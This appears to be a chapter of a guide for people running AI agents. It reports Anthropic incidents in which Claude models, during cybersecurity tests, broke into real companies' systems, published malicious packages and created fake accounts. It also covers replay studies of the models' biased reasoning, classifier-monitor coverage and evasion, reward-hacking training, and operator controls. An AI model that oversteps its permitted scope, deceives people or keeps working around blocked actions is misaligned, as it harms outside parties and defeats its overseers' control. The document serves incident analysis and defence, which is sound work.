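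The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, which never happens in a test that runs without a break. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. As a result, Anthropic did not catch it even when testing the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

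Several weeks of testing had shown no sign that the word limits did harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small is hard to detect, since finding a 3-point difference 80% of the time would take about 1,240 tasks at the sensitivity Liu and Han calculated for software repairs.

The complaints were confusing because each change affected different users on different dates. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms depended on when people used the product and which features they relied on. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April, yet Nolan's article about the complaints appeared on the 14th. Complaints can continue after a fault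 is fixed, and anyone who had not updated the program may still have had the bug. An operator who only matches complaints to release dates could easily blame the wrong release.

Anthropic could confirm almost immediately that its API, through which other companies' software calls the same models, was unaffected. This suggested that the cause was something its products added to the models. To investigate the word limits, the team removed lines from the instructions and measured the effect of each, a method called *ablation*. When many tests are run, a single 3% drop could be chance, but this one appeared with two models and removing one sentence had little downside, so Anthropic removed it at once.

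The team asked Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 to review the faulty code again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could read all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The bug came from the interaction between Claude Code's context handling, the API and the model's reasoning feature, so a reviewer who saw only one of these could reasonably approve the change.

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the harness, not the models, caused all three faults. This seems right, though the word limits also show how a scaffold tuned for one model can affect others. Anthropic now tests every change to the instructions on each model separately, and restricts instructions meant for one model to that model. More of its staff now use the exact version customers have. Changes that might make the agent less capable go out gradually, after a trial period. The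 company also credited users who sent specific examples its engineers could reproduce.

### Security tests left open to the internet

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three. Anthropic later found a fourth, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious.

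In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The instructions stated that the model had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. But the model could reach the open internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. Neither company had noticed. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that stop customers from using them for hacking.

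| Model | What it did | How it described its targets | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered the systems of a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and took user data | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
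| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its own target shut down | Part of a replica of the internet | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system after accidentally cutting off its own target | Part of the exercise | The run used up its tokens |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models. The models had been given a false statement about their environment and had, "arguably reasonably", assumed that the systems they found were simulated. They had also used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own. Even then, Anthropic criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish its package, including trying to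 obtain money.

This first verdict, which Anthropic published a week after starting its review, treated the models' written reasoning as a reliable account of what they believed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, Anthropic still attributed the internet access to the misconfiguration but promised a deeper analysis.

That analysis, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), appeared on 9 September and withdrew the earlier claim about what the models had believed. It identified two faults in the models, *biased reasoning*, which meant interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing the task when that could do harm. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The models stayed on their assigned task throughout,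 and the company found no sign that they tried to hide what they did.

### Whether the models could tell what was real

The new verdict relies heavily on replays in which the team changed what the model saw. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the tools' replies. Language models also did much of the grading, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

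The team first showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from its run, one at a time and without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the results as signs of a real system in only three places, or 1% of its actions. In 72% it described them as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the run stopped it from doing so.

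The deployment may have contributed to the difference between the original run and the fresh copies. The fresh copies had not seen the earlier conversation, which included a false statement about internet access, and they were asked a direct question that nobody had asked during the run. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the false statement from that of the model's commitment to its plan.

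When questioned shortly after it settled on its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged in about 88% of replies that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 this had fallen to about 15%, although the evidence that the internet was real had kept growing. After the scaffold first compacted the conversation, around action 870, the figure dropped to almost zero and stayed there while the model published its package. It rose to about 40% after the second compaction, around action 1,690. Anthropic does not explain these changes, but they suggest that the compaction summaries influenced what the model said about its surroundings, which makes the summaries worth reading when diagnosing a long run.

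Other answers changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of replies when asked normally, and in 27% when told that the operators would not read its answer. When it admitted some chance of harm and the team asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% when challenged. It had received no new information about the target in between, so a misconfigured network can't explain the change.

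Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated, the translations suggested that the model took its environment to be real. These tools can produce false content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

The research model tested the question more seriously, spending about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet was real, but it got the wrong answer. It classified 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while a separate copy that was shown the same items one by one classified 66% that way. The mistake was not a fluke, because the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time when the team replayed the period.

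The model's decision to stop may have been due to chance. In July, Anthropic had cited that decision as a reason for cautious optimism. But when the team replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances are linked, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

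### Which facts changed what the models did

If a false belief about the internet had been driving Mythos 5, evidence against that belief should have changed its actions. The team added such evidence, including genuine security certificates, just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as before. In replays from an earlier point, when it was only exploring the network, it acted outside the sandbox 74% to 89% of the time, whatever evidence it saw.

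When the replays included an extra line of tool output identifying the host as live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Telling the model the truth would probably have prevented this attack, so the deployment's false statement mattered. But an agent that needs to be told so directly is a poor fit for work where the evidence is usually less clear.

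Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It wrote openly that the company was real and assumed the company had agreed to take part. The team tested this by adding different facts to the record.

| Added to the record | Only read pages or data | Scanned, changed data or tried to get past a login | Total that engaged the real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
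| A notice on the company's system barring access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no clear difference, as expected for a model that already believed it was. The notice barring access cut the rate of the more serious actions to a tenth, and no replay with the operator's note led to contact. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per row, so a true rate of up to about 6% could still produce a result of zero.

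Here the deployment did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack, and the model raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the team asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When the team then asked who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted, so it could reach the right answer but needed to be prompted.

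The misconfiguration was similar in both cases, but the two models went wrong in different ways, so a fix for one might do nothing for the other. An operator who had investigated only Mythos 5 might have concluded that agents need to know whether their environment is real, and one who had investigated only Opus 4.7 might have concluded that they need to know what they are allowed to touch.

### Reminders and a way to stop

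The team also tested a message telling Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. When the message was the last thing in its context, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the message, 45% with two turns and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

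The model lost attention to the message, but the scaffold controls how far the message is from the action and could repeat the rule before every risky step. Even in the best position, the reminder failed one time in ten, so it can't replace a network block. The experiment also began after the model was already on its way to causing harm. Stating the limit at the start might have led it to choose another plan.

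In July, Anthropic thought this likely and suggested that a clear statement of scope might have kept Claude off the internet altogether. Its later simulations make that doubtful for Mythos 5, because the model still went beyond the stated scope in most runs.

The research model's trouble began when its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, making its task impossible. The team added a command to the model's instructions for ending the task if the environment had failed. The model had to justify using the command but would face no penalty. Such a command works best before the agent has found something else to try. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

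Clear evidence had a limited effect when the research model had no exit. When the team showed it only unambiguous signs that the internet was real, the model never attacked the real systems, but it always began to look for other targets that might be simulated. Anthropic suspects that a model in this position would eventually mistake a real system for a simulated one. The experiment changed the command and the promise of no penalty together, so it is unclear whether the command alone would have been enough.

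In the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 realised that it had made its task impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's scaffold made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into somebody else's system. Anthropic is less worried about this model than about the other three, largely because it tried to stop. But the model was still partly at fault, because it never questioned whether it had permission.

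### Other models in the same position

The team also replayed these runs with other models. The next table shows the share of replays in which each model avoided the harmful step on its next turn. The figures are approximate because Anthropic published them as a chart.

| Model | Mythos 5's run | Research model's run | Opus 4.7's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that made the original run | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
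| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 held back consistently. Opus 5 always held back in one situation and almost never in another, so an operator who had tested it only in the first would have wrongly expected it to hold back in the second. These replays covered a single turn, and the newer models were continuing a record written by another model, so the results may not reflect how they would behave from the start.

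Anthropic therefore also built simulated tests that ran from the beginning. In one, the model could find the flag only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%. The harmful actions included faking an identity, deceiving a person and breaking into an outside system.

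The company warns against taking these rates literally. The test program was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use meets an impossible task with unclear limits. The exact ranking of the models also depends on details of the test program.

A more awkward problem is that in every harmful run, the model had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. These runs show that a model treats "this is only a test" as permission, which is dangerous because it can be wrong about being in a test, but they don't necessarily show that it would attack a real company.

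The same tendency appeared in simulations of ordinary software, data and server-maintenance jobs that the agent could not finish without crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most likely to do this, although its own chart shows the older Sonnet 4.6 at 70%.

There is also some direct evidence from training. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where only accepting failure earned a reward. Anthropic released the other because employees found it much more usable and alignment tests showed only a small difference, but it now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, the company gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of such tasks. That copy averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is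 better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both faced the same test scenarios, so the difference comes from the model. Anthropic has still not found a single root cause.

### Evidence from outside the misconfigured tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had enabled internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5 still acted beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. AISI found such actions in one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

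This makes it harder to blame the earlier incidents on an accidental connection. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but less striking results. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence about a model even when its reasoning mentions a simulation.

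The deployment was still at fault. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and has since strengthened its own isolation and monitoring. A closed network would have stopped every model in these incidents from reaching outsiders. By Anthropic's figures, switching to Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 would only have made an attack less likely.

It is also unclear how much better the newer models are. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If this awareness makes a model more careful, its test results will look better than its behaviour in real use. In Anthropic's simulations, however, models that thought they were in a test were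 more willing to do harm, which would make test results look worse than real behaviour.

An outside investigation may settle some of this. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine all four incidents. METR would have wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and could speak to employees, who were allowed to share confidential information. The first agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October it published a separate, lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic had the right to block that review's publication.

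## Adjusting the controls and confirming the repair

Most operators can't retrain a model that behaves as Mythos 5 did, but they control its instructions, its permissions and the rules for stopping it. Suppose the supplier-report agent has emailed one of the suppliers a draft showing what the company pays that supplier's competitors. The trajectory shows that the agent took the address from a contact list where someone had filed the supplier under "finance team".

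### The order of work

The operator should first stop the harm by halting the agent and any other runs that use the same list, and by asking the supplier to delete the email. Halting the scaffold may not be enough, because a program the agent started earlier can keep running. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises operators to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its access to the network and the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The operator should also save the trajectory before anything overwrites it.

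Next, the operator cuts the agent's permissions. The agent loses its email login but can still write drafts, so useful work continues during the investigation. Removing the email tool only from the model's tool list would be weaker, since a script might still have the login. The operator can cut permissions within minutes because doing so doesn't depend on the diagnosis.

The operator then corrects false information and repairs broken tools, in this case by fixing the contact list and looking for other misfiled entries. An operator who skips this step may write an instruction that works around the fault, such as "never email the finance team", which will confuse the agent in later runs once a colleague corrects the list.

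The operator changes controls only after this, one at a time, and retests after each change. A suitable first change might be to restrict the email tool to company addresses. If the tests go well, the operator gives the agent more access in stages. In an emergency, adding several safeguards at once is sensible, but the operator won't know which of them worked and should test them separately before removing any.

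The next table suggests where to start.

| Symptom | Check first | First adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses systems or records outside the job | Which login or tool made this possible | Remove that permission, then state the scope |
| It invents results or tries strange workarounds | Whether it had the data and tools to do the job | Repair what was missing and add a way to give up |
| It breaks an early instruction late in a long run | Whether the instruction survived compaction | Have the scaffold reinsert the instruction word for word |
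| It sends or pays for something twice | Whether the first attempt had worked | Give each write a unique key, and check before retrying |
| Runs often reach their time or cost limit | Whether the agent was still making progress | Raise the limit if it was, or end idle runs sooner if it wasn't |
| Runs end normally with wrong results | Whether the agent saw the correct data | Add a check that uses a different source |
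| Reviewers approve bad actions | How many requests they get, and whether they can judge them | Ask for approval less often and explain each request better |
| A safeguard blocks harmless work | Which rule it applied | Narrow that rule and leave the others on |
| Behaviour changes although the operator changed nothing | Versions of the model, scaffold and outside services | Return to the last version that worked |

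### Scope, authority and a way to give up

A statement of *scope and authority* lists the systems and records the job covers, the actions the agent may take and the people who can grant exceptions. It is the first remedy for an agent that assumes it has permission, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it attacked a real company. Its main drawback is some extra text at every step.

Such a statement can fail if it describes the environment instead of setting a rule. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If a connection turns out to exist, the first wording still forbids using it, while the second is false and may lead the model to explain away evidence that it is online.

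Instructions are also a poor way to control who may ask for what. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent that installs security patches. A malicious employee from outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. To prevent this, the tool that deletes files would have to check who made the request.

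Operators also cannot foresee every shortcut. ASD (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. Few people would think to forbid such actions when asking an assistant to book a gym class.

A *way to give up* is a command that ends the run with a report of why the job can't be done. It gives the agent an alternative to inventing results or trying risky workarounds. ASD similarly recommends that the agent, by default, stop when uncertain and pass the case to a person. The agent will sometimes abandon a job it could have finished. The operator can measure this by counting how often it gives up on tasks it has completed before. The command can also fail, as it did in the fourth Anthropic incident, so the operator should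 test it before launch. Someone also has to read the reports, or the abandoned jobs will go unaddressed.

### Permissions, approvals and blocked actions

*Tool and credential permissions* address harmful actions that the job doesn't require. They take time to set up, and some runs will fail for lack of access. Permissions that outlast the need for them are a common weakness. In another of ASD's examples, the system checks a customer-support agent's access only at the start. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, which keeps relying on the old approval to use account functions that should need a fresh check every time. Checking access at every call would narrow this gap, as would logins that expire when the job ends. ASD also recommends preventing agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs.

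An *approval point* makes the agent wait for a person to approve an action that is hard to reverse. This takes time and attention. If an agent does 100 runs a day and asks for approval twice in each, and each answer takes a minute, someone has to spend more than three hours a day on approvals. Approval fatigue is one problem. Another common one is letting the agent decide when to ask, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval. ASD wants the system's designers or operators to decide this.

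*Blocking single actions* means that a separate program, often another model, inspects each proposed action before the scaffold carries it out. It can catch actions that the permissions have to allow in general, such as deleting files in a folder where the agent works. But the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the run. If the program wrongly blocks one harmless action in 200, a run of 30 harmless actions has a 14% chance of at least one wrong block. When that happens, the agent may find another way to do the job, or the run may fail.

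### Limits, compaction, retries and checks

*Limits on time and spending* stop loops and runaway bills, but they also cut off some runs that would have succeeded. They can do damage if they stop an agent halfway through a set of changes. If the agent is stopped after moving 40 of 90 invoices to new categories, the accounts are left split between the old system and the new one. The scaffold should apply such changes all together or not at all. The spending limit also has to cover the combined spending of an agent and its subagents. If each subagent has its own allowance of $5, an agent that starts 20 of them can spend $100 without any of them exceeding its limit.

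*Compaction settings* determine when the scaffold shortens the context and what it keeps word for word. Changing them can help when an agent loses rules or treats an early guess as a fact. Keeping more text makes every later step more expensive and may preserve old errors. One solution is to store the scope, any approvals and any unresolved doubts in a separate record and have the scaffold insert it unchanged after each compaction. The operator has to test this on runs long enough to trigger compaction. Anthropic's tests, for example, never triggered the Claude Code bug that needed an idle hour.

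*Retries* address temporary faults such as a dropped connection. They can repeat an action that had already worked, and they can hide a fault that is getting worse. If a service fails 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, and the scaffold tries up to three times, only one request in 1,000 fails on every attempt. If the failure rate triples to 30%, that rises to 27 in 1,000, which is still easy to miss among other failures. The scaffold should therefore log every attempt, including failures followed by a successful retry.

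An *independent check* addresses runs that end normally with a wrong result, though it adds a step and will sometimes reject correct work. It needs different evidence from the agent's own. In the earlier freight example, a check that added up the same 200 of 260 invoice rows would confirm the wrong total, while a comparison with the company's bank payments would probably expose it. ASD recommends confirming critical facts against several sources and having redundant agents check each other. As with voting, redundant agents will help less if they run on the same model.

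### Rollback and the model version

*Rollback* means returning the data or the deployment to an earlier state. It limits how long a mistake does damage, but it requires storage and discards any good work done since the last save. It can't recall an email, and an operator may be unable to reverse a change in somebody else's system, such as the gym's. Rollback can also be incomplete. If the operator restores last week's scaffold but keeps the notes the agent wrote under the faulty one, the agent may read those notes and repeat the mistake.

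*Pinning* the model means asking the provider for one fixed version instead of the latest. It protects the operator from changes in behaviour caused by the provider's updates. Switching to a different model can help when a fault persists after the operator has corrected the rest of the system. Both changes require retesting. A pinned version also misses improvements, and providers eventually withdraw old versions. Because some providers change a model without changing its name, the operator should regularly rerun a small, fixed set of tasks even with a pinned version.

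### What Anthropic's safeguards would have caught

An operator who adds a blocker needs to know what share of dangerous runs it would stop. In September 2026, Anthropic tested two of its existing safeguards on three of the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems. Neither safeguard had been active during the incidents, because both raise too many alarms during legitimate hacking exercises.

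The first was the action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent work with little human approval. The classifier checks every proposed action that no explicit rule allows. If it denies one, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, Claude Code prompts the user for approval.

| Model in the incident | Actions the classifier would have denied | Usual behaviour after a denial | Average wait for three denials in a row |
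|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Tried similar actions, which the classifier often denied too | 7 actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Stopped attacking the real company but kept gathering information | 11 actions |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack | More than 3,000 actions |

The last column is calculated from the denial rates, assuming that each denial is independent of the one before. Real denials probably come in clusters, which would shorten the wait. Even so, a user would probably have heard about the first two runs quickly and might never have heard about the third. The question also only helps if somebody is there to answer it.

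Anthropic suspects that the classifier missed most of the research model's actions because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier had instructions not to block. How much the classifier catches therefore depends heavily on the case, and a good result on one incident is weak evidence that it will do well on the next. Anthropic replayed only a few runs from the point of a denial, so it doesn't know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have found a way around the block.

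The second safeguard was a set of classifiers that look for hacking. They would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions openly described an attack exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every run, and one flag is enough to end a session. But they would also stop a legitimate exercise, so an operator can't choose a safeguard on coverage alone. A model's explanation of its actions can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

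Operators can test a blocker on their own saved failures in the same way. The share of actions it denies matters less than whether it denies the first harmful one. For the supplier-report agent, a blocker that allowed the email and then denied everything afterwards would be useless despite its high denial rate. Operators should also test the blocker on successful runs to count the harmless actions it denies.

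### Repairs in several layers

Anthropic had already begun to add safeguards in August. In its post of 31 August, it acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models while it added more safeguards, and briefly paused its own tests too.

Under the new practices, testers verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed and that the task has a solution. The model first tries to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access, and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The instructions for the test itself state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits.

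A new classifier monitors Anthropic's own tests for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. Unlike auto mode, it ends the task and alerts a person when it blocks an action. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation. It searched the records of recent tests and found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a breach of outside systems.

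These layers are useful together because they fail for different reasons. A wrong network setting doesn't switch off the classifier, and a solvable task gives the model less reason to test either control. However, Anthropic made the changes at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. Anthropic later found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. This is encouraging, but it built the monitors in response to the same incidents, so new kinds of failure would be a harder test.

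### What only the developer can change

An operator can't change what a model learned in training. Reid and colleagues point out that much of an agent's skill at planning and using tools comes from the work of the organisations that train the models. Training can also teach bad habits. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them, including some that were broken and some that a model could pass by cheating. It returned flagged tasks to training only after fixing them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

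To study the effects of such flaws, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic found that a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. An operator could contain such a model or choose another, but only the developer could change its training.

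Other controls belong to the services an agent uses. Only the gym's software supplier, for example, could make the booking system refuse an early reservation. Reid and colleagues describe this as a general pattern. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can change the rules for all of them. When its agents deal with other companies' agents, it depends on shared agreements, and on the open internet it may depend on public infrastructure that nobody fully governs.

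### Confirming that the repair worked

Suppose the agent emailed the wrong person in 5% of test runs, and after the repair the operator sees 60 runs without the error. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of 60 clean runs would be 0.95^60, or about 5%. Sixty clean runs are therefore fairly good evidence that the repair helped, but 20 would not be, because an unrepaired agent would have a 36% chance of producing them.

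As with a reliability target, confirming a repair takes more runs when the failure is rarer. To keep the chance of an unrepaired fault passing by luck at 5% or less, the operator needs 14 clean runs if the failure rate before the repair was 20%, and 299 if it was 1%.

The original failure rate is usually an estimate too. If the 5% came from five failures in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 1.6%, and at that rate an unrepaired agent would produce 60 clean runs nearly 40% of the time. Sixty clean runs also do not prove that the failure has gone, because a repair that only lowered the rate from 5% to 2% would pass the test 30% of the time.

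With replays, the operator can skip many of these runs. If the agent chose the wrong address in 70% of replays from the step where it reads the contact list, an ineffective repair would produce three clean replays in a row only about 3% of the time. Replays test only the recorded situation, though, so the operator still needs some complete runs with other lists and reports.

As with replays, trying several repairs makes it more likely that one will appear to work by luck. With five useless changes and 60 runs of each, the chance of this is 21%, so the operator should test whichever repair looks best on another 60 runs before relying on it.

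A test of the repair must also give the failure a chance to occur. While the agent has no email login, it can't email a supplier, so no number of clean runs would show whether correcting the contact list worked. Once the email tool accepts only company addresses, the operator should count the messages it rejects. If the agent still tries to email suppliers in 5% of runs, the tool is preventing the harm but the cause remains. The operator might accept that, or might keep diagnosing in case the agent finds another way to send the report.

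### Rerunning old tasks and testing other models

A repair can break tasks that used to succeed. If the repair limits the email tool to company addresses, the agent can no longer ask a supplier about a missing invoice. The operator therefore has to rerun old tasks as well as the one that failed. Mullen and Gunderman argue that the main purpose of such tests is to show that a change to the instructions, tools or model hasn't made the agent worse overall.

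For a simple task with one best solution, they suggest a test that requires a particular step. For a complex task, the test should judge the outcome, because the agent may take an unexpected but correct route. A test for the email failure should therefore check who received the report. It shouldn't require the agent to open the contact list first, since the address might already be in its instructions.

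Comparing the old and new versions task by task can reveal harm that a small change in the average would hide. Suppose the operator runs both versions on the same 200 tasks, and only the old version succeeds on 13 of them, while only the new one succeeds on 3. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Both versions need fresh runs for this comparison. If the operator reran only tasks that had succeeded in the past, the success rate could fall but not rise, even if nothing had changed.

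A fix for one model can harm another. The word limits that Anthropic wrote for Opus 4.7 made an older model's code worse as well. An instruction such as "check the total again before reporting it" may help a model that skips checks, but make a model that already checks carefully keep checking until it reaches its turn limit. Models can also respond differently to the same safeguard, as Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 did when the classifier denied their actions.

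An operator who uses several models should therefore test each repair on all of them and apply it only where it helps. When a new model replaces an old one, the operator can test whether the agent still needs each repair. Removing an unnecessary instruction shortens the prompt at every step and avoids confusing the new model.

### Official guidance and wider access

Governments have begun to publish guidance for organisations that run agents. ASD and its partner agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never giving them broad or unrestricted access, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. They also ask organisations to decide in advance who is legally accountable for an agent, and to consider whether using a simpler solution or dropping the process would carry less risk.

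The document contains more than 100 recommendations, divided into sections for developers, vendors and operators. It gives no figures for how much each one reduces failures, so operators can't use it to compare their value. Until security practices mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. A small company could reasonably start with narrow permissions, a tested backup and a working halt command.

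The NCSC's advice of August 2026 starts with how much autonomy the job needs. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, short-lived logins and named people responsible for its operation. It also warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model or scaffold. This fits Anthropic's finding that one such safeguard, a classifier, would have denied only 7% of the actions in one incident. The NCSC calls this advice interim and will eventually replace it with formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises its earlier recommendations, which were to start small and plan for failure, including how to respond to it.

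*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers what to do after an agent exceeds its limits. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies note that they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The practices include verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work, coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. In the email example, the people affected would include the suppliers whose prices the agent disclosed.

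The US agencies define an incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take. The definition therefore excludes cases where an agent follows an instruction that an attacker planted in an email, although the damage may be the same. An operator needs a response plan that covers both kinds of event.

Once a repair has passed its tests, ASD recommends expanding access and autonomy in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to increase or reduce them. The supplier-report agent might first only write drafts. It could then email three named colleagues with a person's approval, and later without it. Reports to the board would still need approval. Each stage makes new failures possible, so success at writing drafts is no evidence that the agent will choose the right recipients. The operator should set the number of test runs and the acceptable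 failure rate for each stage before that stage begins.

ASD also recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For this agent, one attempt to email an address outside the company could return it to only writing drafts until a person has read the trajectory.
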